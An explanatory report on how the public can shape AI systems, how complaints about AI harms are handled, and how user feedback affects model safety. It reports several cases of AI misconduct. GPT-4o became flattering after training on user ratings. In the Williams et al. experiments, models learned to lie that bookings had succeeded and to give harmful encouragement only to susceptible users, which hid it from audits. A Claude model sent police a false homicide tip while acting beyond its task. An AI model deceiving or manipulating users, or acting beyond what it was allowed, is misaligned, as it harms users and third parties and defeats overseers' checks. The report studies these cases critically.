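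Both OpenAI and *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* suggest personalization as one way to handle users' differing preferences. Each user could have a blunt chatbot or a gentle one. But this works only when the answer mainly affects the person who asked for it. If a user asks for tailored propaganda, that user's preference isn't enough to justify writing it, because it will also affect the people who receive it.

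### The council that opposed "adult mode"

Expert advisers can consider such side effects at length, so they might have more influence than a survey. OpenAI introduced the members of its advisory council in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* on 14 October 2025. It had already written in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that the council would advise but that OpenAI "remains accountable for the choices we make".

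Hours after the introduction, Sam Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults, which surprised even OpenAI's staff. Altman then defended the decision against critics, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*.

OpenAI briefed the council on this "adult mode" in January 2026. All eight members opposed it, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarized in Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. They warned that erotica could make users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways to access it. One member cited users who had killed themselves after becoming attached to the chatbot, and said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* adds that the company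 had already told the council it would go ahead despite their concerns.

Data supported the worry about minors. OpenAI's age-detection system at one point mistook about 12% of minors for adults. With roughly 100 million underage users a week, about 12 million of them would have passed as adults.

OpenAI postponed the feature in early March and put it on hold indefinitely later that month. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) attributes the decision partly to the advisers. Android Authority mentions only staff and investors, and reports that the investors saw large risks for a small commercial benefit. OpenAI said it wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. Its employees had also raised concerns, and one executive who opposed the feature had lost their job.

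OpenAI ended up doing what the council wanted, but the council's advice was evidently not enough by itself, since the company kept working on the feature after hearing it. The advice may have strengthened the case of employees who already had doubts, especially once the press reported it. This is placation on Arnstein's ladder, because OpenAI chose the members, told them its plan and kept the final decision for itself.

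The case also complicates the argument for listening to the public, because a large share of OpenAI's survey participants wanted erotica for adults. The council considered dangers that the survey left out, so its advice deserved more weight here. A panel of ordinary people told about the 12% error rate might well have agreed with the experts.

### Public tests and uninvited reviews

Public red-teaming events let people without technical jobs look for faults in AI systems. The best-known took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. About 2,200 people tested eight companies' language models through 21 challenges, such as getting a model to produce false information or reveal a hidden credit card number. They held more than 17,000 conversations with the models.

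Such an event brings in people who would never work at an AI company and who may try things its staff wouldn't. But it is still only consultation, because the organizers choose the challenges, visitors have only a short time at the keyboard, and each company decides what to do with the results. The number of conversations shows that people took part, but not how many faults the companies fixed.

Civil society groups can test a product that is already on sale without an invitation. In October 2026 Common Sense Media, an American child safety group, published a review of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens. The group called the product an unacceptable risk and found that it failed in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). The testers also found that guardrails OpenAI was said to have included did not work as promised (Harrison Dupré, 2026,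 *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*).

A review of this kind is hard to place on the ladder. Common Sense Media chose its own questions and published its own conclusions, so it had more freedom than OpenAI's advisory council or embedded evaluators have, but it had no formal power over what OpenAI did next. Still, parents who read such a review can keep their children off the product, so it could reduce harm even if the company changes nothing.

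### What studies find inside companies

For "Going public" (2023), Groves and colleagues interviewed 12 industry practitioners and subject experts about public participation in commercial AI labs. The interviewees generally thought participation was good for society, but they described it as expensive and scattered between teams, and said companies had little reason to be open about using it. The researchers concluded that participation gave the people involved no decision-making power and had little lasting effect on the labs. For "The Participatory Turn in AI Design" (2023), Delgado and colleagues reviewed recent research papers and interviewed 12 AI researchers and practitioners. They found that projects mostly consulted people about parts of a design rather than letting them shape its purpose.

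Twelve interviews can't show how common a practice is, and companies have run larger exercises since then. Later reviews still reach similar conclusions. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of research, finds clear evidence that major AI companies have explored democratic methods but no sign that they have meaningfully adopted them. It also reports that the experiments OpenAI funded under the name Democratic Inputs to AI had trouble with frequent shifts in public opinion, biased selection of participants and polarizing subjects.

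None of these studies measured whether participation reduced harm. The best result so far is Huang and colleagues' lower bias score, which comes from a laboratory test of a model that the public never used.

### Objections to asking the public

Critics suspect that companies hold these exercises mainly for publicity. *The urban right to AI* (2026), which draws lessons for city governments, warns that organizations can pick the input they like while keeping control of the agenda. The record at Anthropic and OpenAI partly supports this suspicion, although OpenAI did explain why it rejected popular proposals. Publishing such reasons doesn't force a company to listen, but it helps outsiders notice if the company accepts only the advice that suits its business. OpenAI could easily do the same for its expert council, whose unanimous opposition people outside the company learned about from a newspaper.

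Binding votes would go further, but companies can write the rules so that the votes rarely count. Facebook promised in 2009 to follow users' votes on its policies if at least 30% of active users took part. In 2012 nearly 670,000 people voted, and about 88% opposed a set of changes that included abolishing the votes. Facebook had around a billion users, so a binding result needed some 300 million votes, and the company made the changes anyway. A small panel chosen by lottery would avoid the turnout problem. A company could start by letting a panel decide questions where a mistake is easy to reverse, such as how readily a chatbot should give political opinions.

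Participation can also mean unpaid work, which is why the Forum on Information and Democracy asked companies to fund it. Cost is a poor reason not to run surveys. Huang and colleagues paid the raters who compared their models at least $15.50 an hour, and at that rate, paying 1,000 people for an hour each costs $15,500. Sustained work costs much more, particularly for a small rights group that has to take staff away from other projects. *The urban right to AI* argues that organizers must budget for participation rather than treat it as volunteering.

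The people who take part may also not represent the public. Requiring English, as OpenAI did, excludes most of the world. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) tries to correct this problem in the human ratings companies use to train models. It replaces whichever raters are available with panels that match the population on chosen characteristics, or weights raters to achieve the same balance. The paper acknowledges that demographic quotas are an imperfect stand-in for people's values.

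Even a perfectly representative panel can include very few of the people most at risk. A group that makes up 0.5% of the population would have about five members on a panel of 1,000, too few to influence a vote or even to show what the group thinks. A company that wants to know whether its chatbot harms blind users should recruit blind users. Representative panels are better for questions that affect everyone, like how to balance free speech against protection from abuse.

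Finally, lay people may not understand the technical risks, but they don't need to estimate those risks themselves. In the "adult mode" case, engineers could measure how often the age check failed, and psychologists could judge the danger of dependence. Whether adults' freedom is worth the remaining danger to minors is a moral question, on which engineers have no special authority. Technical and moral questions aren't always this easy to separate, because experts disagree and their framing can push a panel toward one answer. That is a reason to let panels question experts with opposing views, and to give panels days rather than minutes.

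### Decisions too large for a company survey

Some decisions may not belong to companies, however well they consult. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, in the California Law Review, praises Anthropic for resisting the US government over military uses of Claude. But it argues that legislatures, treaties and the public should determine whether AI may identify bombing targets, so that the answer doesn't depend on one chief executive's courage.

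*AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a poll in which 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI down. Yet executives and officials negotiated the White House Accord in private, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up their own Standards Authority for Frontier AI to coordinate testing and incident reports. The companies compare it to the body through which American brokers regulate themselves, but Austin points out that a government agency supervises the brokers' body and none would supervise the AI companies' version.

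A poll can show that people want standards without showing which standards they would choose. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, propose a citizens' assembly that represents all of humanity and is independent of companies and governments. They compare the AI race to hunters who could catch a stag together but will each settle for a hare if they expect the others to give up. Companies and governments might slow down if they trusted their rivals to do so. The essay argues that this takes both verification and a witness every side believes, and that evaluators the companies engage can't reassure a rival government.

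The assembly would come closer to shared decision-making than anything the companies have tried if governments and companies agreed to act on its conclusions, but they have no obligation to do so. Its members couldn't tell for themselves whether a developer was keeping to the agreed pace, so they would still need evaluators with access to the companies.

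## What happens when someone complains about an AI system?

Companies offer several ways to complain about an AI system, and it is easy to pick the wrong one. A user who presses a thumbs-down button gives a rating. The company may use it in training but probably won't answer it or treat it as a complaint, even if the output was a false accusation. In a report, the user identifies a harmful or illegal output and asks the company to act on it. In an appeal, the user asks the company to reverse its own decision, usually a ban. In a claim for remedy, someone who has been harmed asks the company to put the harm right through a correction, an apology or money.

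### A false accusation, from report to correction

Suppose a neighbor tells Tomasz, a school caretaker, that a chatbot calls him a convicted thief. Years ago he testified against a colleague who had stolen from the school, and the chatbot has confused the two men. Tomasz has never used the chatbot. A good complaint process would handle his case roughly as follows.

1. The company accepts his report even though he has no account. He attaches the neighbor's question and a screenshot of the answer, and learns when he can expect a decision.
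2. Software sorts the report from thousands of complaints about slow or rude answers, and a person checks the category. A false criminal accusation could cost a caretaker his job while it waits in the wrong queue.
3. An investigator asks the chatbot about Tomasz 50 times, in Polish and English, with web search on and off. The accusation appears in 14 answers, all with search off, so the chatbot isn't copying it from a web page.
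4. The investigator compares the answers with the court record and decides that the accusation is false.
5. The company explains to Tomasz what it found and offers to stop the chatbot from mentioning his name.
6. Tomasz appeals. He also sells honey, and doesn't want the chatbot to refuse to discuss his business. Someone who had no part in the first decision agrees with him.
7. The company tries a narrower correction and asks the 50 questions again. If the accusation never appears, it probably turns up in fewer than 6% of such answers. That may still be too many, so the company tests again with new wording and with its next model.

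In the EU, Tomasz could also rely on data protection law, which doesn't require him to be a user. He can ask the company to correct inaccurate personal data, and it normally has a month to respond. If it refuses, he can complain to a data protection authority. The privacy group noyb filed such a complaint in 2025 for Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian whom ChatGPT had falsely described as a convicted child murderer. The answer also included true details, such as Holmen's home town, which made it more believable.

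### Why correcting a model is harder than deleting a post

A language model generates each answer from billions of numbers set during training, so the accusation against Tomasz may appear in one answer and not in the next. A moderator can delete a post on a social network, even if copies remain elsewhere, but an engineer can't remove the accusation this way because the model doesn't store it as a sentence.

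The quickest fix is a filter that blocks certain outputs. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped mid-response when it was about to write certain names, including "Jonathan Turley" and "David Mayer". Turley is a law professor whom ChatGPT had earlier accused of sexual harassment, citing a newspaper article that didn't exist. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged Mayer's name by mistake. Such filters affect everyone who shares the name, and they miss accusations that identify a person only by job and town.

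Letting the chatbot search the web before it answers can help people who have plenty of accurate pages written about them, but a caretaker may have none. Engineers can also train the model further to stop it from making the claim, but this may change other answers, and the claim may come back. In "An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety" (2024), Łucki and colleagues found that training on just ten unrelated examples could restore most of the dangerous knowledge that a leading method had supposedly removed from a model. Retraining from scratch on better data would be more thorough, but it costs far too much for one complaint. And if anyone can download the model, the company can't correct the copies people already have.

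In its privacy policy, OpenAI has warned that it may not be able to correct every inaccuracy about a person, and has offered to remove the person's information from ChatGPT's answers instead. Removal is a reasonable second choice for someone the chatbot has falsely accused of murder, but a much worse one for someone like Tomasz, who wants it to describe him accurately.

### Eight tests of a complaint system

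The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) sets the usual standard for companies' complaint procedures. Its Principle 31 lists eight criteria, which Ipieca, an oil and gas industry association, calls the benchmark for complaint procedures outside the courts.

| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Legitimate | The people it is meant for trust it, and someone answers for its fairness |
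| Accessible | They know about it, and get help if they have trouble using it |
| Predictable | The steps, likely time frames and possible outcomes are clear |
| Equitable | They can get the information and advice they need to argue their case |
| Transparent | They hear how their case is going, and the public learns how well the procedure works |
| Rights-compatible | The outcomes and remedies respect human rights |
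| A source of continuous learning | The company uses complaints to prevent further harm |
| Based on dialogue | The company consults users about the design and tries to settle complaints by talking |

These criteria are not law, and they mostly concern procedure. A later United Nations report noted that the principles list criteria for complaint procedures without explaining what makes a remedy effective. A company could therefore answer every complaint politely and on time without providing a remedy to anyone.

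In 2026, ChatGPT, Claude, Google's Gemini and the companion chatbot service Character.AI did best on access. OpenAI's *Report Content* is a web form for reporting illegal content and violations of OpenAI's policies. Users can also report advertisements and customized versions of ChatGPT from within the product, though OpenAI had no such option for ChatGPT Sites. Gemini has a link for reporting legal problems with an answer, and Google has a separate form for requesting corrections to inaccurate personal data. Character.AI lets users report a character or a single message. Banned Claude users can appeal through an online form, but according to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, they must log in with the banned account to open it. That requirement makes sense for bans, but the form doesn't help someone like Tomasz.

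According to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, the company's official contact point for users in the EU is an AI chat, though people can also telephone. OpenAI asks people to write in English and uses translation tools if they can't. Someone complaining that ChatGPT misunderstands Hungarian may doubt that these tools will translate the complaint correctly.

The companies do worse on predictability. OpenAI aims to review reports "as quickly as possible", and Anthropic promises to answer appeals as soon as it can and asks for patience. Neither gives a number of days. A banned user who runs a business with Claude can't tell whether to wait for an answer or switch to another product.

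OpenAI also promises little explanation. According to its *Transparency & content moderation*, OpenAI "may notify" people of the reasons when it acts against them, and tells people who reported something, "as appropriate", whether it acted. In Britain, according to OpenAI's *UK Online Safety Act*, it follows up on a report only if it needs more information or has something to add. Someone there who reports a dangerous answer may therefore never learn whether anyone read the report. OpenAI did improve its appeals process during the year. In May it told users to appeal by email or through its support service, and by the end of July it had a dedicated form.

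Anthropic lets users banned for violating its usage policy log in and export their data, which helps make the complaint process more equitable. They can check what they wrote before disputing the ban, although the export doesn't show what Anthropic's detection system flagged.

Companies' complaint systems are weaker on legitimacy and remedy. A company that reviews its own bans is judging its own mistakes, and if an appeal succeeds, OpenAI promises no more than to reverse the action. People with serious injuries have had to go to court, because report buttons offer nothing comparable to a legal settlement. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle lawsuits from families who said that Character.AI's chatbots had harmed their children, some of whom had killed themselves.

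It is harder for outsiders to tell whether the companies learn from complaints or discuss them with the people who make them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, an advocacy group, tested ChatGPT's reporting system and concluded that it fell short of baseline expectations (Brandstätter, 2025, *ChatGPT’s reporting system fails to protect child users, advocacy group warns*). OpenAI has since changed its reporting channels, so somebody should repeat the test.

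### What the ban figures show

Anthropic publishes the clearest figures on appeals. The latest are in *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), and the earlier ones are in *Platform Security* (2025) and *System Trust and Reporting* (2025).

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Share of appeals upheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
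| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | about 1,000 | about 2.9% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, and bans rose almost eightfold over the next six months. Part of the rise may come from a change in what Anthropic counts. In August 2025 it described the bans as enforcement of its usage policy. By January 2026 it also included bans for violating its terms of service and for using Claude from unsupported countries.

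The 10.6% figure covers only the roughly 3.5% of banned users who appealed, and they probably differ from the rest. A spammer with 500 accounts may just open more, while a teacher with one account and a good explanation is more likely to appeal. If every ban without a successful appeal was correct, Anthropic made 42,000 mistakes, or 0.4% of its bans. If the other banned users had equally good cases, it made about 1.2 million, or 10.6%. The figures don't show where in that range the actual number falls.

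The rise in successful appeals is just as hard to interpret. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, or its reviewers may have become better at admitting them. To find out, it could have independent reviewers check 1,000 randomly chosen bans, including ones that nobody appealed. If they found 10% were wrong, the share among all bans would probably be between 8% and 12%.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives worldwide figures for government requests for users' data and for the reports OpenAI sent to the American clearinghouse for child sexual abuse material (126,597 in the first half of 2026), but no totals for bans or appeals. Anthropic sent the clearinghouse 15,079 reports in the same period, and at least 97% of them came from automatic detection. Users' complaints evidently matter less for harms that software can recognize by itself than for something like a false accusation, which looks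 like an ordinary sentence to a filter without the facts.

OpenAI publishes spreadsheets for the EU on the reports and complaints it handles, including median handling times. According to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, a median of "0 hours" means up to half an hour. For a broad category of content, OpenAI takes the median of the subcategories' medians without weighting them by volume. A subcategory with three reports therefore counts as much as one with 3,000, so the published figure may be far from what a typical person experienced.

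### What the law requires

Europe's most detailed complaint rules are in the Digital Services Act, which legislators wrote mainly for services that store and publish what users post.

- Hosting services must offer notice and action for illegal content, decide promptly and tell the person how to contest the decision.
- Online platforms must let users challenge moderation decisions free of charge for at least six months, and can't leave the review entirely to software. Small companies are exempt.
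- A user who is still dissatisfied can go to a dispute settlement body certified by a regulator. Its decisions don't bind the platform, but the platform pays the fees if the user wins.
- Regulators appoint the trusted flaggers, and platforms must give their reports priority.

Chatbots fit these rules only partly. A hosting service stores information that its users provide, such as a character that someone has written for Character.AI or a customized version of ChatGPT in OpenAI's catalog. But the false statement about Tomasz comes from the company's own model. If courts treat such statements as the company's own content, his best argument will probably be under data protection or defamation law.

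The European Commission's designation of ChatGPT as a very large search engine won't by itself solve this problem. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine, OpenAI must not only give researchers access to data but also assess and mitigate the risks of ChatGPT's search function, undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports. These duties could force OpenAI to examine how false answers affect society, but they don't give Tomasz a way to have his complaint heard.

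The companies have also interpreted the law's scope differently. OpenAI's report for 2025 covers ChatGPT, its search function, customized versions and developer forum, and the video generator Sora. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only some features of Claude.ai and notes that the EU's reporting templates don't always suit this kind of service.

Even the services that the rules fit best often break them. KPMG examined the independent audits of large platforms and search engines for 2024/2025 and found that 43% gave a negative opinion on the duty to notify people promptly of a decision and explain how to challenge it, more than for any other duty. Outside review may therefore be worth having. According to the European Commission, dispute settlement bodies handled more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025,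 and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. The platforms' overall error rate must be lower, because people with strong cases are more likely to go that far, but without outside review the platforms would have left the overturned decisions in place.

Article 85 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, lets anyone with grounds to believe that somebody has broken the Act complain to the national market surveillance authority, the regulator that checks whether products follow the rules. Complainants don't have to be users or have suffered harm, so a patients' association could complain based on its members' reports. The authority must take complaints into account in its work, but Article 85 doesn't entitle anyone to compensation or a correction. A false answer from an AI system also doesn't necessarily breach the Act.

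### An ombudsman for AI

The ombudsman that the Forum on Information and Democracy proposes for unresolved complaints could fill some of these gaps. States could create a new office or give the job to an existing one. If no friendly solution was possible, the ombudsman would represent the person complaining. The Forum also proposes that developers and deployers carry the burden of proof when someone has suffered damage, which would help people like Tomasz, who can't inspect the model or the company's records.

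The Forum gives the ombudsman two roles that may conflict, mediating disputes and representing complainants. A company will be less open with a mediator who may later represent someone against it. It would be better to give the roles to different staff, or to have the ombudsman decide the case, as Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service does. That service is free for consumers, and its final decision binds the firm if the consumer accepts it.

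Another problem is the number of cases. About 356,000 appeals by Claude users in the first half of 2026 had not led to a reversal. If 1% of those users went to an ombudsman, it would receive more than 3,500 cases in six months about one company's bans alone. An ombudsman should probably start with serious harms, such as false accusations and dangerous medical advice, and take ban cases only when the user has lost something important. It would also need the power to demand a company's logs, because otherwise it would have little evidence except screenshots.

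Company procedures would still be useful, because a correction within a week helps most people more than a favorable ruling two years later. In the UN's scheme, reproduced in Shift's *Pillar 3*, courts and other state bodies are the foundation of the system, and companies' own procedures can settle problems early.

### When the person harmed isn't a user

AI agents can affect people who never chose to use them. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was testing Claude Haiku 4.5 by having it invent and carry out tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page about an unsolved murder had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. The model filled it in, writing that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area", although the website did not describe the perpetrator. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) adds that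 Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, enter personal data or buy anything, but not to submit forms.

The police website marked Claude's false tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Two days after telling them, Anthropic published its account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In it, the company wrote that this and similar cases had minimal real-world impact, and that it had notified every government agency involved. Anthropic switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior, and began changing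 its training.

Anthropic is right that the impact was small, but it was lucky that the website treated the tip as spam. Otherwise, detectives could have spent days looking for a witness who didn't exist, and the victim's family might have heard that somebody had come forward. Even a complaint procedure that fully met the UN's criteria wouldn't have helped, because neither the police nor the family knew there was anything to complain about.

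When an AI agent causes a problem for outsiders, the developer has to find it and tell them. Developers could make this easier by having agents identify themselves in every form they submit and give an address for complaints. They could also keep a searchable record of those submissions. A police force that received a strange tip could then ask within the hour whether an agent had written it.

Outsiders who discover a problem may still struggle to get attention. In October 2024, Drew Crecente found a Character.AI chatbot that used the name and yearbook photo of his daughter, Jennifer, who was murdered in 2006. The company removed the chatbot after Crecente's brother complained on X. The brother is a journalist with a large following, which most bereaved families can't call on.

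### Do complaint systems reduce harm?

No study appears to measure whether a chatbot's complaint channel made its users safer, but research in health care suggests that complaints are good for locating problems. In "Identification of doctors at risk of recurrent complaints" (2013), Bismark and colleagues analyzed 18,907 formal complaints against 11,148 Australian doctors over about a decade and found that 3% of the country's doctors accounted for 49% of the complaints. A regulator that looks for patterns would therefore know which doctors to look at first. An AI company could likewise discover that a few faults cause most of its serious complaints, but only if it groups the complaints by cause instead of closing them one by one.

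Finding the source of harm is easier than showing that complaints reduced it. Kachalia and colleagues (2010) studied the University of Michigan's hospitals, which had begun to admit errors to patients and offer compensation. New claims for compensation fell from 7.03 to 4.52 a month per 100,000 patient visits. This is promising, but the study compared the same hospitals before and after the change, and claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan. Fewer claims may also mean that patients were less angry about the same number of injuries.

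The best evidence about effects on harm comes from two randomized trials in Uganda, though they tested more than a complaint channel. In "Power to the People" (2009), Björkman and Svensson studied 50 rural communities. In half of them, residents received information about how well their local clinic was doing, raised their concerns with its staff and agreed on a plan for improvements. A year later, deaths among children under five were about a third lower than in the other communities. Raffler, Posner and Parkerson later tested a similar program at 376 health centers. Treatment quality and patient satisfaction improved modestly, but child mortality did not fall. The second trial deserves more weight because it was much larger, so the first trial's result was probably due partly to luck or to local conditions.

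One good complaint to an AI company could prevent far more harm than one to a clinic, provided that the company looks for the cause. Correcting a model can protect everyone who uses it, whereas a clinic that corrects an error protects its own patients.

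## Does user feedback make AI models safer?

AI companies train their models to give more of the kinds of answers that users rate highly, and they search users' ratings and complaints for signs that a released model is doing harm. Feedback has helped companies catch bad behavior after release. But rewarding a model for good ratings during training can also cause bad behavior, because people sometimes like answers that are bad for them. OpenAI saw both effects within a few days in April 2025.

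### How ChatGPT learned to flatter

Developers usually refine a language model with reinforcement learning. OpenAI scores answers by combining several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, is safe and follows the Model Spec. For an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, the company added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made a model praise users too much, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. Researchers call this behavior sycophancy. The update added a training signal based on users' ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this signal, together with other changes in the update, weakened the main signal that had been holding flattery in check.

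An example with invented numbers shows how changing the weights can have this effect. Suppose a user asks about a doubtful business plan. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If approval counts for 10% of the total, the honest answer scores higher overall, 0.77 to 0.54. If approval counts for half, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.70 to 0.65, and training makes flattery more common.

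OpenAI had several chances to notice the sycophancy before it released the update. The results of its automated tests looked good, but none of the tests it required before a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. The company also gave the update to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people on the old version. Those who had the update seemed to like it. OpenAI put the users' approval ahead of the testers' unease, which it later called the wrong decision.

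User approval therefore helped make the model flattering, and then made the flattering model look like an improvement to OpenAI. Developers can't detect a fault by asking users what they like if the fault is something users enjoy.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April. Users complained that the model was fawning, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!* By Sunday OpenAI had concluded from early usage and feedback that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which also thanks everyone who had spoken up. OpenAI hasn't said how much the public complaints mattered compared with its own monitoring.

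Complaints could succeed where ratings had failed because they contain more information. A user can write that the chatbot now praises everything, while a thumbs-up records only a reaction to one answer.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let problems with a model's behavior block a launch even when users seem happy. It also said it would give testers' impressions more weight, let volunteers try some models early and announce even subtle updates. This is good evidence that feedback changed what a company did. There is also some evidence that sycophancy decreased. OpenAI reported in its August 2025 system card for GPT-5 that sycophancy was 69% less common among free users, and 75% less common among paying users, than with the latest GPT-4o. These figures compare two different models, so they don't show how much the new release process contributed, and they measure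 the chatbot's answers rather than users' well-being.

### What models learn from approval

An early set of experiments suggests that training on user feedback can lead to worse results than flattery. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe, on feedback from users simulated by other language models. They trained it on the best- and worst-rated conversations, collected new conversations with the retrained model, and repeated the process. They used about 128,000 opening prompts in four settings.

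| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like talks | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage it |
| Booking a trip | Not hearing that the booking had failed | To lie that it had succeeded |
| Advice on a risky choice | A choice that felt good in the short term | To leave out the dangers |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

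The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. In the therapy setting, the researchers then made only 2% of the users willing to reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize those users from descriptions of their character, and it gave harmful encouragement only to them and appropriate advice to the other 98%. A company that checked a random sample of that model's conversations would see almost nothing wrong.

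Two obvious remedies worked poorly. Adding safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, even when they made up 75% of the data, but it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. The researchers also used another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the lying, but the model learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for instance by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

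The experiments show what training on approval can do, but not how often these effects occur in real products. The users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues concede that the advice setting was unrealistic. The models were also small, although the same problem appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, which had up to 27 billion parameters.

Later work with real users supports one of the assumptions behind the experiments. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated. The researchers looked for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, make moral judgments for the user or take over personal decisions, for example by writing every message in a romance. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. The researchers couldn't see how the same users would have rated a better answer,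 so the ratings don't prove that people preferred the harmful one.

They also tested a preference model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. A preference model predicts which answers people will prefer, and its predictions are used to score an AI model's answers during training. On prompts designed to invite harmful answers, the preference model's scores didn't encourage such answers much, but they didn't reliably discourage them either. That is better than raw ratings, but not good enough to replace separate tests.

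*From Preference Data to Personalization*, a 2026 paper by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, found that people don't always reward flattery. It also points out that agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophantic. The researchers studied three collections of human preferences, including Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers. In Chatbot Arena, the preferred answer was more agreeable than its rival in 28% of comparisons and less agreeable in 20%. When users made moral claims that the researchers judged invalid, the gap grew from about 9 percentage points to 23. But in another collection, from annotators in five countries, people slightly preferred the less agreeable answer to such claims. How much flattery a model learns therefore depends partly on whom the company asks and how.

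Removing ratings from training wouldn't eliminate sycophancy either. When the Meta team put a description of the user directly before the question, 14 models wrongly agreed with users about 7 percentage points more often, without any further training. A chatbot that remembers its users could therefore have this problem even if nobody ever rated its answers.

Meta's experience with its own social chatbots suggests giving user signals a minor role. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team found users' reactions noisy, so they relied mainly on trained annotators and used predicted thumbs-ups only to help choose training examples. Even so, they optimised version 12 too heavily for their scoring model. That model rated version 12's answers above the previous version's 71% of the time on users' chats, but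 when real users tried the new version, one measure of their engagement fell by 2.9%. The team now treats any score above 65% as a warning. However, this rule protects engagement, which could be very high for a chatbot that makes people dependent.

### Six real reports among a thousand

Feedback is more useful as a warning, but rare harms are hard to find in it. Suppose a chatbot with 10 million users tells some of them they can stop taking a heart drug overnight, when they should reduce the dose slowly.

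| | People harmed | Other users |
|---|---|---|
| Number each month | 200 | About 10 million |
| Share who report dangerous medical advice | 3% | 0.01% |
| Reports each month | 6 | 1,000 |

The 3% comes from assuming that 30% of the people harmed connect their illness with the chatbot and that 10% of those report it. The other 1,000 reports are mistaken or malicious. Only one user in 10,000 files such a report, but there are so many users that false reports outnumber real ones by more than 160 to 1. If a reviewer recognizes 80% of the real reports and wrongly accepts 5% of the false ones, the reviewer will pass on about 5 real reports and 50 false ones.

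Counting the reports by subject is therefore a better way to find the fault than reading them one at a time. If the false reports fall at random across 500 drugs and other subjects, each subject gets about two a month. The heart drug gets about eight, including the six real ones. False reports alone would bring some subject to eight only about once every two months, so the company has one or two subjects to investigate instead of 1,006 reports. Its staff can then ask the chatbot about the drug a hundred times and read the answers.

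Even when many complaints are irrelevant, they are a much better place to look for the problem than the conversations themselves. If each user has 30 conversations a month, only 200 of the 300 million conversations are harmful. A randomly chosen complaint is about 9,000 times as likely to concern the heart drug as a randomly chosen conversation. Software can search every conversation, but if it wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand, it will produce 300,000 false alarms. The company can use complaints to decide what to search for.

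This method stops working when a harm is very rare. If the chatbot injured 10 people a month instead of 200, the company would receive about one real report every three months, too few to form a cluster. Companies have to test for severe harms before release rather than wait for complaints.

### Who doesn't complain

Some people never notice that they have been harmed, so those who report a harm may also differ from those who suffer it. Sharma and colleagues found that users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs because of Claude still rated those conversations above average. Users who had acted on its advice or adopted its judgments gave lower ratings, often because they regretted it. A company that relied on ratings would therefore learn about a message a user regretted sending sooner than about a false belief the user still held.

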